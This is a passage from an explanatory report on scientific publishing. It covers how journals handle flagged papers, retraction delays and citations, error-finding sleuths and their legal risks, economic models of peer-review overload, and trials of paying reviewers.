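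If the authors cannot settle the matter, the editor may ask their university to investigate, because a journal cannot search a laboratory's records or interview its staff. An inquiry can take years, and a university has some reason to be lenient with its own researchers. But journals usually act once an official inquiry has established misconduct. In three studies that Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite, between 73 and 90 percent of the papers involved received a notice or retraction.

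### How many flagged papers journals act on

Journals issue notices for far fewer papers when the only evidence is a reader's complaint. In the PubPeer sample, comments reported errors or misconduct in 14,290 papers, and journals had issued a notice of any kind for 21.5 percent of those papers.

Several investigators have also followed up the papers they reported. In 2014 and 2015, Elisabeth Bik reported the 782 papers with duplicated images from the 2016 study to their journals. She gave one count of the results to Science Chronicle (2019) and another in Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026). In *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (2018), Bik, Fang and colleagues tracked 59 papers from *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, which took part in the study. In July 2025, Aquarius and colleagues checked what had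 happened to the 243 problematic brain-injury studies they had identified. The table also includes 25 papers that the conference speaker had reported two and a half years earlier.

| Flagged papers | Number | Any notice | Retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubPeer sample (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós) | 14,290 | 21% | about 11% |
| Bik's papers, by 2019 | 782 | 31% | 6% |
| Bik's papers, by April 2026 | 782 | 61% | 23% |
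| Brain-injury studies (Aquarius and colleagues) | 243 | 35% | 8% |
| *Molecular and Cellular Biology* (Bik and colleagues) | 59 | 78% | 8% |
| Conference speaker's papers | 25 | 84% | 76% |

The rates vary partly because some investigators waited longer before counting. Journals retracted 44 of the papers Bik flagged in about the first five years and another 133 in the next seven. Some journals are also more willing to act than others. In the PubPeer sample, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* issued notices for 38 percent of its flagged papers and *Oncotarget* for 13 percent. The 25 papers in the last row are too few to generalize from, and may have been unusually clear cases.

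Not every flagged paper deserves a notice, so the 21.5 percent understates how often journals respond to valid complaints. People also disagree about which complaints are valid. An earlier study of PubPeer comments concluded that only nine papers in its sample required action from the journal, but Ortega and Delgado-Quirós reviewed the same classification and counted 31.

A correction doesn't always solve the problem. Journals had corrected 55 of the brain-injury studies, but in nine of those Aquarius and colleagues found new faults or old ones the correction hadn't fixed. One journal initially replaced an image without telling readers.

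### How long a correction takes

In the PubPeer sample, journals took 296 days from the comment to publish a correction and 541 days to publish a retraction. The delay since publication is longer, because somebody first has to notice the fault. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median of 18 months from publication to retraction for rheumatology papers, and this delay has not changed significantly since the 2000s. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found a median of 22 months for papers on microRNA, a type of molecule that regulates genes.

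These medians understate how long the process takes, because they leave out papers that journals have yet to retract. One of Bik's papers, reported in 2015, was retracted in 2024. In May 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a BMJ Group journal had retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns. The process can be slow even when an author requests a retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), Elsevier was still investigating one paper in November, a year after plagiarism allegations and an author's request to retract it.

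Publishers vary widely in how long they take to retract papers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports a median delay of 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, and an average of five years at PLOS. A shorter delay does not necessarily mean that a publisher is more diligent, because withdrawing batches of recent conference papers lowers the average and reopening ten-year-old cases raises it.

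### Citations after a retraction

A paper may already have had most of its influence by the time a journal issues a retraction or other notice. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a study of clinical trials that had raised integrity concerns. When journals issued notices, they did so an average of five years after publication. Citations of trials with and without notices peaked after about four to five years, then fell at similar rates. The researchers found little evidence that retractions or other notices meaningfully affected citations.

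Authors who cite a retracted paper often seem unaware of the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers*, a study of 7,813 retracted biomedical papers, found that only about 5 percent of the passages citing them after retraction acknowledged the retraction. In leading journals, citations fall quickly after a retraction but often rise again later, according to research summarized in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025).

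Mark Hanson, who led the study of publishing growth mentioned earlier, doubts that retractions achieve much. He told Bradford, in *Rising Retraction Rates*, that scientists move on from bad studies and that a prominent editorial note would be enough. Jennifer Byrne, who investigates fraudulent cancer research, objects that laboratories waste time and money trying to build on experiments that never took place. Both may be right, because specialists often learn from colleagues which results to ignore, but newcomers and people from other fields have only the published record.

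### How many papers journals retract

The Retraction Watch Database, the most widely used count, held more than 66,000 retractions in August 2026 and was growing by nearly 500 a month. The Problematic Paper Screener, a website that searches the literature for signs of fraud, lists more than 134,000 "annulled" papers, a category that includes withdrawals and removals as well as retractions.

Retractions peaked in 2023 because of one publisher. Wiley bought Hindawi, discovered that paper mills had placed many articles in Hindawi's journals, and retracted 11,000 of them, according to Retraction Watch's account of its testimony to Congress. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* puts all retractions in 2023 at more than 10,000 and Hindawi's at more than 8,000. Smaller mass retractions have followed. One Sage journal retracted nearly 700 articles in April 2025, and Elsevier's *Heliyon* retracted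 620 during that year, up from at most 24 the year before, according to RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*.

A publisher can retract hundreds of papers on the same grounds, such as evidence of a corrupted review process, without examining the science in each one. Yearly retraction totals are therefore a poor guide to how many individual complaints journals can investigate.

At 500 a month, retractions total 6,000 a year, about 0.13 percent of the 4.7 million articles Dimensions listed for 2020. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) gives a similar current rate of around 0.2 percent. Under the low estimate given earlier, that 1 percent of papers involve serious misconduct, 47,000 of the 2020 articles would be affected, nearly eight times the number of retractions a year. According to Bradford, scientific misconduct and other ethical violations account for only 60 percent of retractions,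 so the true gap would be wider.

Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, compares the rise in retractions to cancer screening, because more people are looking, with better tools, and so they find more cases. The rise does not show that fraud is becoming more common.

### The tools and the people who use them

Some of these tools look for odd language. Authors who copy text sometimes run it through paraphrasing software to evade plagiarism detectors, and the software replaces technical terms with absurd synonyms. Investigators call these "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". The Problematic Paper Screener searches for known examples, and people then read the papers it flags. This method will probably catch fewer new papers, because language models can paraphrase without making such mistakes.

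Bik checks images by eye and with two programs, Imagetwin and Proofig. Imagetwin has a library of about 75 million images and can recognize one that an author has flipped, resized and presented as a different protein.

A few people do much of this work. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee (2026), examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 58 percent had received a PubPeer comment beforehand. The ten most prolific commenters had written the first comment on 27 percent of all 800, or about 216 papers. The comments may not have caused every retraction, because some journals may already have been investigating. Bishop also could not credit the many commenters who used temporary pseudonyms.

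Finding a fault can be much quicker than resolving it. Bik spent about a minute on each paper, so scanning all 20,621 took roughly 344 hours. Staff at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* spent an average of six hours resolving each duplication after publication. At that rate, journals would need about 4,700 hours to deal with the 782 papers Bik flagged, nearly 14 times as long as Bik took to find them.

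The same figures give a rough estimate of the work needed to check images across biomedicine. PubMed, the main biomedical index, adds about 1.5 million papers a year. Scanning them all would take 25,000 hours, the equivalent of 13 full-time jobs. If 3.8 percent had duplicated images, as in Bik's sample, journals would have to resolve 57,000 cases, which would take 342,000 hours, or about 180 full-time jobs. Many PubMed papers contain no images of this kind, so the real figures would be lower, but the estimate covers only one type of error.

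### Lawsuits and harassment

Investigators can face personal attacks and lawsuits. Critics have tagged members of Bik's family on social media and written to conference organizers calling Bik a fraud.

The best-known lawsuit concerns Data Colada, a blog by the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons. In June 2023 they presented evidence that someone had altered data in four papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor who studied dishonesty. Gino denied misconduct, as Mother Jones' *Why Are So Many Studies Being Retracted?* notes, and in August sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed every claim against the bloggers and the defamation claims against Harvard, but let Gino proceed with her claim that Harvard had breached her contract. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. The investor Bill Ackman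 was funding Gino's defense by January 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

The ruling is encouraging for critics who publish their evidence, because the judge treated the bloggers' conclusions as protected opinion based on disclosed facts. But the case took 13 months to reach that ruling, and the three bloggers relied on more than $300,000 in donations for their legal costs. A graduate student with the same evidence might reasonably have decided not to publish it, or to post it anonymously.

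### Attempts to pay for the work

Most investigators are volunteers, but several programs have begun to pay some of them. ERROR, which researchers at the University of Bern started in 2024, pays people up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine an influential published paper, plus a bonus that increases with the seriousness of the errors they find. The authors must agree to take part and also receive a payment. Their cooperation gives the checkers access to data and code, but authors who suspect serious problems in their paper can refuse.

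The Medical Evidence Project checks published papers without asking for permission. Its director is James Heathers, who helped to devise the GRIM test for impossible averages, and the funder Open Philanthropy has given it $900,000 over two years. Dreger explains in *How to spot errors in medical research publications* that the project's analysts concentrate on papers that influence medical treatment and look mainly for statistical inconsistencies. Correcting even one influential paper could matter a great deal. European guidelines, for example, once recommended beta blockers before major surgery based on trials that were later discredited by misconduct. In one case, the project found statistical flaws in a surgeon's animal study, which was the only published report supporting the main product of the surgeon's own company.

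The project belongs to the Center for Scientific Integrity, the nonprofit behind Retraction Watch, which has also hired two investigators on one-year contracts. The center's *Announcing ‘The Ctrl-Z Award’* describes a $2,500 prize, introduced in 2026, for scientists who correct substantial errors in their own work. The center won the Einstein Foundation's 2026 institutional award for promoting quality in research, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

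Investigators could also earn money through the US False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen sue an institution that defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute recently paid $15 million to settle such a case. Such rewards could attract skilled investigators, but only to cases that involve federal money and strong evidence of fraud.

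These correction efforts cost far less than ordinary peer review. The Medical Evidence Project spends $450,000 a year, less than a ten-thousandth of the $6 billion that LeBlanc and colleagues estimated reviewers' time was worth.

### False accusations and the right of reply

PubPeer's moderators require comments to contain only "Facts, logic and publicly verifiable information". Bishop checked 345 comments on papers from British universities and found that all followed this rule. But moderators do not investigate whether the alleged fault is real, so a comment can follow the rule and still be wrong. Authors can reply beneath the comment, and Bishop found some convincing rebuttals. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós note that many authors still feel defenseless against anonymous accusers.

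Careful investigators seem to raise few false alarms about images. Aquarius and colleagues first suspected image problems in 250 brain-injury studies and cleared seven after hearing from authors or editors or looking again, though the team itself judged most of the remaining cases. Automated accusations are riskier. The statcheck program posted its results for thousands of psychology papers on PubPeer, and in the set of tests discussed earlier, 40 percent of its flags were false alarms.

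Real faults in a paper also don't necessarily mean misconduct. Bik and volunteers flagged about 90 papers co-written by the bioengineer Ali Khademhosseini, many with duplicated or relabeled images. Briefly's *Science sleuths raise concerns about scores of bioengineering papers* reports that the authors supplied original data, that journals corrected many of the papers, and that institutional reviews reported no evidence of misconduct by Khademhosseini. Bik has also had to correct one of her own papers, after critics noticed traces of a group that the authors had cut from an image.

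A fair hearing takes time, so journals cannot remove all of the delay without condemning some innocent authors. But they could warn readers sooner by publishing an expression of concern while the inquiry continues.

### Whether it could replace review before publication

Some reformers would publish papers first and leave readers to find the faults. This has advantages because readers have no deadline, can compare papers with one another and usually choose ones they know how to judge. They also concentrate on prominent work. In the PubPeer sample, 79 percent of the papers with reported problems came from the most influential quarter of journals, which publish about 44 percent of articles. An error in a paper that nobody reads does little harm, so this focus may be a sensible use of limited time.

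Most papers get no public scrutiny, even in fields with a bad reputation. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) covers 153,943 papers on RNA molecules that do not code for proteins, a favorite subject of paper mills. Its figures imply that about 6 percent had a comment on PubPeer and 2 percent had been retracted. A paper may have no comments because it is sound or because nobody has checked it.

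The brain-injury studies suggest how much readers can miss. The 243 problematic papers had appeared between 2008 and 2023, some in well-known journals. Aquarius and colleagues themselves found the problems in 231, and other PubPeer users identified only five. Papers that few people notice can still do harm. The team came across these while preparing a systematic review, which combines every relevant study, however obscure, to decide which treatments deserve a trial in patients.

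Readers also cannot notice what a journal doesn't tell them. A Canadian pediatrics journal published 138 case studies over 25 years without mentioning that the patients were fictional, and had to correct all of them.

When the same check can be done before or after publication, doing it before takes less time. *Molecular and Cellular Biology* spent an average of 30 minutes on each problematic manuscript when it screened images before publication, compared with six hours afterward. Authors waiting for publication have a strong reason to find the original image quickly. Ten years later, they may have lost the files, changed jobs or hired a lawyer.

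## How overload makes review less reliable and attracts more submissions

Errors that reviewers miss take much longer to fix after publication, so it matters whether rising submissions make reviewers miss more. Some researchers argue that overload also attracts more submissions. If reviewers with too many papers make less predictable decisions, authors have more reason to submit papers they would otherwise have sent elsewhere.

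Most researchers do not send every paper to the most prestigious journal in their field, because it would probably reject the paper and they would lose months waiting. This self-screening spares reviewers a great deal of work, but authors will keep doing it only as long as they can roughly predict what reviewers will decide.

### When it pays to submit

Bergstrom and Gross, whose paper appeared in *PLOS Biology* in February 2026, model this choice. An elite journal has room for a fixed share *k* of all the papers a field produces, and another journal publishes everything else. Each author has a private but imperfect sense of their paper's quality. Submitting to the elite journal costs *c*, partly in delay, and acceptance there is worth *v*. An author with a probability *a* of acceptance submits only if

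*v × a > c*

The journal accepts papers whose review score is above a cutoff, which it sets so that the accepted papers exactly fill its space. In equilibrium, the least promising paper that anyone submits is accepted with probability *c/v*, and the journal accepts a share *k* of all papers.

To calculate *a*, suppose that quality has a variance of 1 across papers and that an author's impression equals the true quality plus an error that also has a variance of 1. Half of the variation in authors' impressions is then error, so an author with an impression *x* should expect a quality of only *x*/2. If the review score has an error with variance σ², the probability that it exceeds a cutoff *y* is

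*a = Φ((x/2 − y) / √(½ + σ²))*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As σ grows, the result depends less on *x*, so a better paper gives its author less of an advantage.

Bergstrom and Gross illustrate the model with *k* = 0.2 and *v/c* = 5, which means the journal has room for a fifth of all papers and authors submit if they have at least a 20 percent chance of acceptance. The first row of the table gives the solution for this case, and the other rows show what happens when either the review error or the reward doubles. The last column compares the average quality of accepted papers with that of the true best fifth, on a scale where an average paper is zero.

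| Review error σ | Reward-to-cost ratio | Authors who submit | Submissions accepted | Quality of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 55% | 37% | 76% |
| 2 | 5 | 66% | 31% | 56% |
| 1 | 10 | 74% | 27% | 73% |

Doubling the review error increases submissions by 20 percent, even though the number of papers written stays the same. The additional submissions come from authors who were previously right not to submit.

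Bergstrom and Gross complete the cycle by letting review error grow with the load, because editors with more papers must either ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less suitable ones. In one example, the review error is σ = 0.25 + √*L*, where *L* is the share of papers that go to reviewers. If the journal reviews everything it receives, doubling the reward raises the share of authors who submit from 54 percent to about 76 percent. About 19 points of that rise come directly from the larger reward, and only about three from the added error. The cycle also makes a temporary surge last longer, which Bergstrom and Gross suggest may help explain why reviewers' behavior has not returned to normal since the COVID-19 pandemic.

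Bergstrom and Gross think that, under reasonable assumptions, the process is unlikely to continue until every author submits every paper, and they told UW News that peer review "isn't going to suddenly collapse". The journal's limited space slows the process, because each extra submission increases competition for that space and so discourages other authors.

This brake is weaker at machine-learning conferences, which tend to accept a roughly constant share of submissions regardless of how many they receive. If the journal in the first row always accepted 37 percent of submissions, doubling the review error would raise the share of authors who submit to about 90 percent instead of 66 percent, almost eliminating self-screening.

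### What resubmission adds

In the one-journal model, a rejected author gives up on prestige and publishes elsewhere. Bergstrom and Gross also consider several equally prestigious journals that a rejected author can try in turn. As rejected papers circulate, the journals have to become more selective. Fewer authors find it worthwhile to submit, but those who do try several journals, so the total reviewing load rises. Noisy reviewing adds to the load because it makes a rejection weaker evidence that the paper is bad, so more authors have good reason to try again.

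In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. If the journals together have room for a fifth of all papers, only the best fifth are submitted, and their authors keep trying until a journal accepts them. Review then serves only to deter other authors from submitting. If the benefit of publication is five times the burden of submitting, the weakest of the submitted papers has a 20 percent chance of acceptance each time and needs five submissions on average.

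Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, work out how long an author should persist. Suppose acceptance at a prestigious conference is worth *V* times as much as publication in a venue that takes everything, and each round of delay reduces the value of any publication to a fraction η of what it was. An author who knows the paper's quality should keep submitting if its chance of acceptance in each round is at least

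*(1 − η) / (V − η)*

If the prestigious conference is worth twice as much and each round of delay reduces the paper's value by 10 percent, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. A paper with exactly that chance needs 11 rounds on average, or 33 reviews at three per round. A paper with an even chance needs only six reviews. Borderline papers can therefore take up most of reviewers' time. Real authors give up sooner than this, especially in fields where a paper soon goes out of date. If each round of delay halved the paper's value, the threshold would rise to 33 percent.

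Authors who keep resubmitting rejected papers also lower the quality of what a conference accepts. If a conference sets its cutoff at the quality it wants, some weaker papers will eventually draw generous reviewers and get in. To keep them out, it has to set the cutoff higher and reject many good papers several times before accepting them. Zhang and colleagues simulated this process with parameters estimated from ICLR's 2020 and 2021 reviews. Assigning more than three reviewers to a paper rarely improved the balance between quality and workload, but more accurate reviews often did. In a simpler version of the model, giving new reviewers a paper's earlier reviews reduced the workload, sometimes only slightly, without lowering quality.

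*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to separate the effect of resubmission from that of a growing research community. Language models played researchers who chose topics, submitted papers and reviewed one another's work over ten simulated years. When the number of researchers grew but nobody could resubmit, the supply of reviewers grew too, and each active reviewer still had only a little over two reviews to write. With resubmission but no growth, each had 6.64. With both, 61 percent of the submissions in the tenth year were papers that reviewers had already seen.

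Stricter acceptance increased reviewers' workload in a simulation by Jin and colleagues. They compared a constant acceptance rate of 30 percent with one that fell from 28 to about 20 percent over the decade, as it did at ACL. The number of new papers was almost the same, but by the end reviewers were writing an average of 5.5 reviews a year under the falling rate and 4.6 under the constant one. These numbers depend on how persistent the simulated authors are. Those authors are language models, and people may give up sooner or later than they do. Newcomers in the simulation can also review as soon as they arrive, so it probably understates the strain that growth causes in a field where many authors are beginners.

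Journals add to the pressure on reviewers by competing for the same people. Bergstrom and Gross show this with a separate model in which each paper takes up one reviewer. Suppose the value of a review to a journal falls steadily from +1 for the best reviewer to −1 for the worst. The worst reviewer's report is so unreliable that the journal would do better to reject the paper unread. A single journal would use the better half of the reviewers and desk-reject the remaining papers. If three journals share the pool, each gets the full benefit of its own reviews but bears only part of the loss when good reviewers are used up. Together they would use three-quarters of the pool, and their total benefit would be a quarter lower than if they coordinated.

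### A lottery before review

The cycle's strength depends on how fast errors grow with the load. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, assume that the effective error is

*σ × w^β*

where σ is the error when reviewers see every submission, *w* is the share of submissions they actually see, and β measures how strongly the error responds to the load. In their simulations, a moderate increase in review error lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 14 percent, and a doubling lowers it by 22 percent.

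If fewer papers mean better reviews, a journal might gain by rejecting some at random. Tang and colleagues explore this in a thought experiment where authors choose whether to enter a lottery that gives each paper, for example, a 10 percent chance of immediate rejection. Authors with strong papers stay out, but authors with weak papers lose little by entering, because reviewers would probably reject their papers anyway, and as readers they benefit when the journal chooses better papers.

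In a simulation with 100 authors, paper quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and the journal accepts a tenth of the papers. Without a lottery, accepted papers have an average quality of about 0.77, compared with 0.95 if reviewers made no mistakes. With one, the best possible choice of entrants raises the average to 0.84. If authors decide for themselves whether to enter, and care about the literature as much as about their own publications, the average is about 0.80. The benefit shrinks in larger communities, where one author's decision to enter makes less difference.

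All of these gains assume that β is 8. Tang and colleagues chose this high value to make the effects easy to see, but their own estimate from ICLR's scores is about 0.06. They consider that estimate a lower bound, partly because ICLR increased the number of reviews per paper from about three to four between 2017 and 2025, which would hide part of any increase in error. Fitting the same formula to their figures for single reviews avoids this problem and gives about 0.11. The next table shows how much the choice of β matters.

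| β | Error after removing 10% of papers | Error after submissions double | Growth in submissions that doubles the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Falls 57% | 256 times as large | 9% |
| 1 | Falls 10% | Twice as large | 100% |
| 0.11 | Falls 1% | 8% larger | About 500-fold |
| 0.06 | Falls 0.6% | 4% larger | About 100,000-fold |

A β of 8 is not believable for real conferences. With that β, the 42 percent rise in NeurIPS submissions between 2025 and 2026 would have made the error 16 times as large. The 22 percent figure may still be a fair estimate of how much quality would be lost if the error doubled, but nothing in ICLR's history suggests that a realistic rise in submissions would double it.

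Whether the lottery helps also depends on how selective the venue is. Tang and colleagues calculated the smallest β at which it would raise quality if everyone entered. With ICLR's estimated error, β would have to be about 1 at an acceptance rate of 10 percent, and more than 20 at rates of 20 or 32 percent. ICLR accepts about 27 percent of submissions, so this lottery would not help there even if β were 8. A journal with much noisier reviews and a 10 percent acceptance rate would need a β of only about 0.1. A lottery that only weak papers entered would also be easier to justify, but authors would have to recognize their weak papers and volunteer them.

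### When ambitious work becomes cheap

Review can also deteriorate without any increase in the number of researchers. As described earlier, the editor in Achim's model uses scope as a sign of a project's quality. Scope separates stronger from weaker researchers only while

*the benefit of being taken for a stronger researcher ≤ the extra cost of the larger project*

Suppose a project takes effort equal to *m* times the square of its scope. Weaker researchers choose a scope of 1 and stronger ones choose 3. A weaker researcher who passes for a stronger one gains a benefit worth 4 units of effort. When *m* is 1, imitation takes 9 − 1 = 8 extra units, so it isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts *m* to a quarter, imitation takes only 2 extra units and becomes worthwhile. The editor can discourage it again by expecting a scope of just over 4 from stronger researchers. If *m* falls to a sixteenth, the required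 scope rises to just over 8.

Reviewers have to examine the additional material. Achim proves that holding constant what weak work gains by imitating strong work eventually takes more reviewing time than any fixed supply can provide. The editor's best response is to treat strong and weak work more alike, giving strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more, so reviewers verify less per hour.

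Reviewers then offer less time, because they volunteer until

*the cost of one more hour = φ × V/T*

where *V* is the amount of verified knowledge, *T* is total reviewing time and φ is how much reviewers value contributing to science. If *V* falls while *T* stays the same, the right-hand side shrinks and reviewers cut their hours, which lowers *V* further. Suppose the cost of another hour rises in proportion to the hours already given, and 10 percent more reviewing would yield about 5 percent more verified knowledge. A loss of 6 percent at constant reviewing time then becomes a loss of about 8 percent after reviewers withdraw.

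Once research takes few enough resources to produce, reviewing time and verified knowledge stop growing and may fall. They level off if the editor stops trying to distinguish researchers by scope, but keep falling if stronger researchers' work still needs a different kind of review. This decline does not occur if the editor can observe quality directly, because researchers then gain nothing by imitating stronger ones. Even if verified knowledge fell, society would not necessarily be worse off, because the research would also use fewer resources.

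Achim's theorem does not establish how far the cost of research must fall before the decline starts, or how large the decline would be. Achim assumes that AI cuts the cost of producing research without making reviewing quicker, and treats faster verification as a separate improvement that would raise both reviewing time and verified knowledge. Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished writing is no longer a good sign in AI-assisted papers, which fits the argument, although polish is not the same as scope. Reviewers told Publons that they refused invitations mainly because they lacked time or expertise. This fits the argument less well, though busy people may still find time for work that seems worthwhile.

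### Whether overload has made reviewers less consistent

Tang and colleagues assume that more submissions make each review less accurate, and the cycle Bergstrom and Gross describe depends on the same assumption. The NeurIPS experiments offer little support for it, although they do not test what happens when each reviewer has to read more papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no clear rise in disagreement between 2014 and 2021 despite the conference's growth, but the number of reviewers had grown too, and Huang found that papers in 2021 still usually received four reviews.

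Tang and colleagues found that ICLR reviewers increasingly disagreed about the same paper. On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical spread between reviewers rose from 0.096 in 2017 to 0.132 in 2025. However, ICLR changed its rating scale during this period. According to Huang, it used a ten-point scale in 2017–2019 and 2021, a four-point scale in 2020 and a six-point scale from 2022.

The spread was between 0.096 and 0.112 in the ten-point years and between 0.131 and 0.136 in the six-point years. Much of the apparent rise may come from the new scale, because the spread barely changed within the six-point years even though submissions more than tripled. Tang and colleagues leave out 2020, when the spread was unusually wide, and attribute the wide spread to the pandemic. But ICLR reviewed those papers in late 2019, before the pandemic, so the four-point scale used that year is a better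 explanation.

In Huang's simulations, most of the rise in disagreement between committees disappears when withdrawn papers are included. With two reviewers per committee, disagreement on papers that reached a decision rose by 0.62 percentage points a year between 2017 and 2025. Including withdrawn papers cut this to 0.21 points, which could easily be chance. The data contain no withdrawals for 2017, but by 2025 authors were withdrawing a quarter of papers, mostly ones with low scores. The remaining papers were closer in quality, so committees would have disagreed about them more often even if reviewers had been as careful as before.

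Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers' agreement in ICLR's first-round scores fell, in part because papers' scores moved closer together. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance between papers fell by a third, while reviewers of the same paper differed no more than before. For an author deciding whether to submit, this has much the same effect as noisier reviewing, because a good paper gives less of an advantage. If the uncertainty attracts more middling papers, submissions become even harder to rank. The cycle that Bergstrom and Gross describe could then occur even if reviewers' work got no worse. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this is happening.

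The clearest damage so far came in 2027, when ICLR used a coarser rating scale and obtained fewer reviews per paper. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the conference and measured the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32 percent. That share fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, and noisier scores explained only 0.7 points of the fall. In the same simulations, the chance that a paper in the best tenth would be rejected rose from one in eight in 2023 to one in four in 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues interpret the changes to the review process as stopgaps to relieve strain, though they have no direct evidence of why ICLR changed the scale.

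### Evidence that would settle the question

Comparisons between years cannot isolate the effect of load, because the papers, reviewers and rules also change. A conference could test it directly by randomly assigning two papers to some reviewers and six to others, then comparing both groups' scores with those of an independent committee. If the exponent β were 8, tripling the load would make the error more than 6,000 times as large, and the busier group's scores would be worthless. If β were 0.11, the error would rise by only about 13 percent. An effect that small would matter much less, and it might be hard to detect even with thousands of papers.

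To test whether unpredictable decisions attract weaker papers, which the experiment would not show, conferences could ask authors at submission to estimate their chance of acceptance and report how many venues have already rejected the paper. If self-screening is weakening, more authors should submit papers they expect the conference to reject. This increase should be largest where decisions have become least consistent, and should remain after allowing for any change in what a publication is worth.

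If Achim is right that reviewers withhold time because it achieves too little, they should accept more invitations when an editor starts screening out weak papers more accurately, even if they are as busy as before. Journals could test this with their invitation records.

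## Paying reviewers and requiring authors to review

Bergstrom and Gross point out that journals short of reviewers cannot raise wages to attract more, as an employer could, because reviewers traditionally work for nothing. A few journals have begun to pay reviewers, while machine-learning conferences have made reviewing a condition of submitting.

### Trials of payment

Some of the best evidence on pay comes from *Critical Care Medicine*, a specialist medical journal. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that ran there from September 2023 to March 2024. The trial alternated between two weeks in which every invitation to review a research article came with an offer of $250 and two weeks in which none did, so whether someone got the offer depended on the date and not on who they were.

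| | $250 offer | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 414 | 301 |
| Accepted | 52.7% | 47.8% |
| Led to a completed review | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| Median time to review | 11 days | 12 days |
| Median quality score out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptances could easily be due to chance, according to the team's conference abstract, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*. The difference in completed reviews is only just statistically significant. Part of it arose because 94 percent of the people who accepted with the offer delivered a report, compared with 88 percent of those who accepted without it. Editors scored only 205 of the 333 reports, so the study could have missed a small effect on quality.

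The journal also paid people who would have reviewed anyway. It paid $51,500 for 206 reports, but the same invitations would have produced about 175 without the offer, so each of the 31 extra reports cost about $1,600. Given the trial's margin of error, the true cost could be anywhere from just under $1,000 to tens of thousands of dollars.

*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports an earlier experiment with about 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Some referees had six weeks to report and others had four, and some of those with four weeks were promised a $100 gift card for meeting the deadline. Cotton and colleagues note that the gift card cut the median review time by eight days. The shorter deadline alone also made referees substantially faster. Neither the shorter deadline nor the gift card had much effect on how many people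 agreed to review or on the quality of their reports.

Between July and December 2024, the journal *Biology Open* ran a pilot that paid reviewers to deliver reports within four working days. Gorelick and Clark (2025) describe it in *Fast & Fair peer review*; Gorelick is the journal's editor-in-chief. The journal signed up 80 reviewers in advance. Some received £600 a quarter for reviewing up to three manuscripts, and others received £220 per manuscript. The editor scored each report 0, 50 or 100, and a reviewer who scored 0 would get no fee and no more invitations, according to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025).

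In the pilot reported in *Fast & Fair peer review*, all 20 manuscripts got a first decision within seven working days. Every report scored the maximum of 100, so the scores can't show whether paid reports were better or worse than others. Reviewers of the paper on PREreview, a site for commenting on preprints, objected that the scale was crude and that the editors knew which reports the journal had paid for.

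In 2025 *Biology Open* made the £220 reviewer fee its default. Reviewers accepted 67 percent of the paid invitations and 23 percent of the unpaid ones it still sent, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. Among reviewers who accepted, 98 percent of the paid ones delivered a report, compared with 87 percent of the unpaid ones. The editor therefore needed about 1.5 invitations for each paid review and five for each unpaid one.

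That comparison is biased in favour of the paid scheme. Its reviewers had already signed a contract, so the harder part of recruiting them was over. The conventional route also handled papers for which the journal had no suitable reviewer under contract and papers transferred from sister journals (Gorelick, 2026, *Biology Open 2025*). Figures for the whole journal avoid this bias. The median time to a first decision after review fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 in 2025, too large a drop for the choice of papers to explain.

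The two biomedical journals paid reviewers similar fees, but reviewing sped up by weeks at *Biology Open* and by only about a day at the other. *Biology Open* chose reviewers who had agreed to its terms, set a short deadline and could refuse to pay for late or poor work. Those conditions probably mattered more than the money, though perhaps few researchers would accept them without pay.

### The cost per published paper

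A journal that pays its reviewers must also pay for reviews of papers it rejects. Under Aczel and colleagues' assumptions, a journal that accepts a share *a* of the papers it reviews spends

*cost per published paper = fee × (1 + 2/a)*

| Share of reviewed papers accepted | Reviews per published paper | Cost at $100 a review | Cost at $250 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4.6 | $460 | $1,160 |
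| 40% | 6 | $600 | $1,500 |
| 10% | 21 | $2,100 | $5,250 |

A journal that doesn't pay extra for checking a revision saves one fee per published paper. *Biology Open* accepts 59 percent of the papers that go through its paid scheme, so it reviews about 1.7 papers for each one it publishes. With two or three reviewers per paper at £220 each, the fees come to between £750 and £1,120 per published paper.

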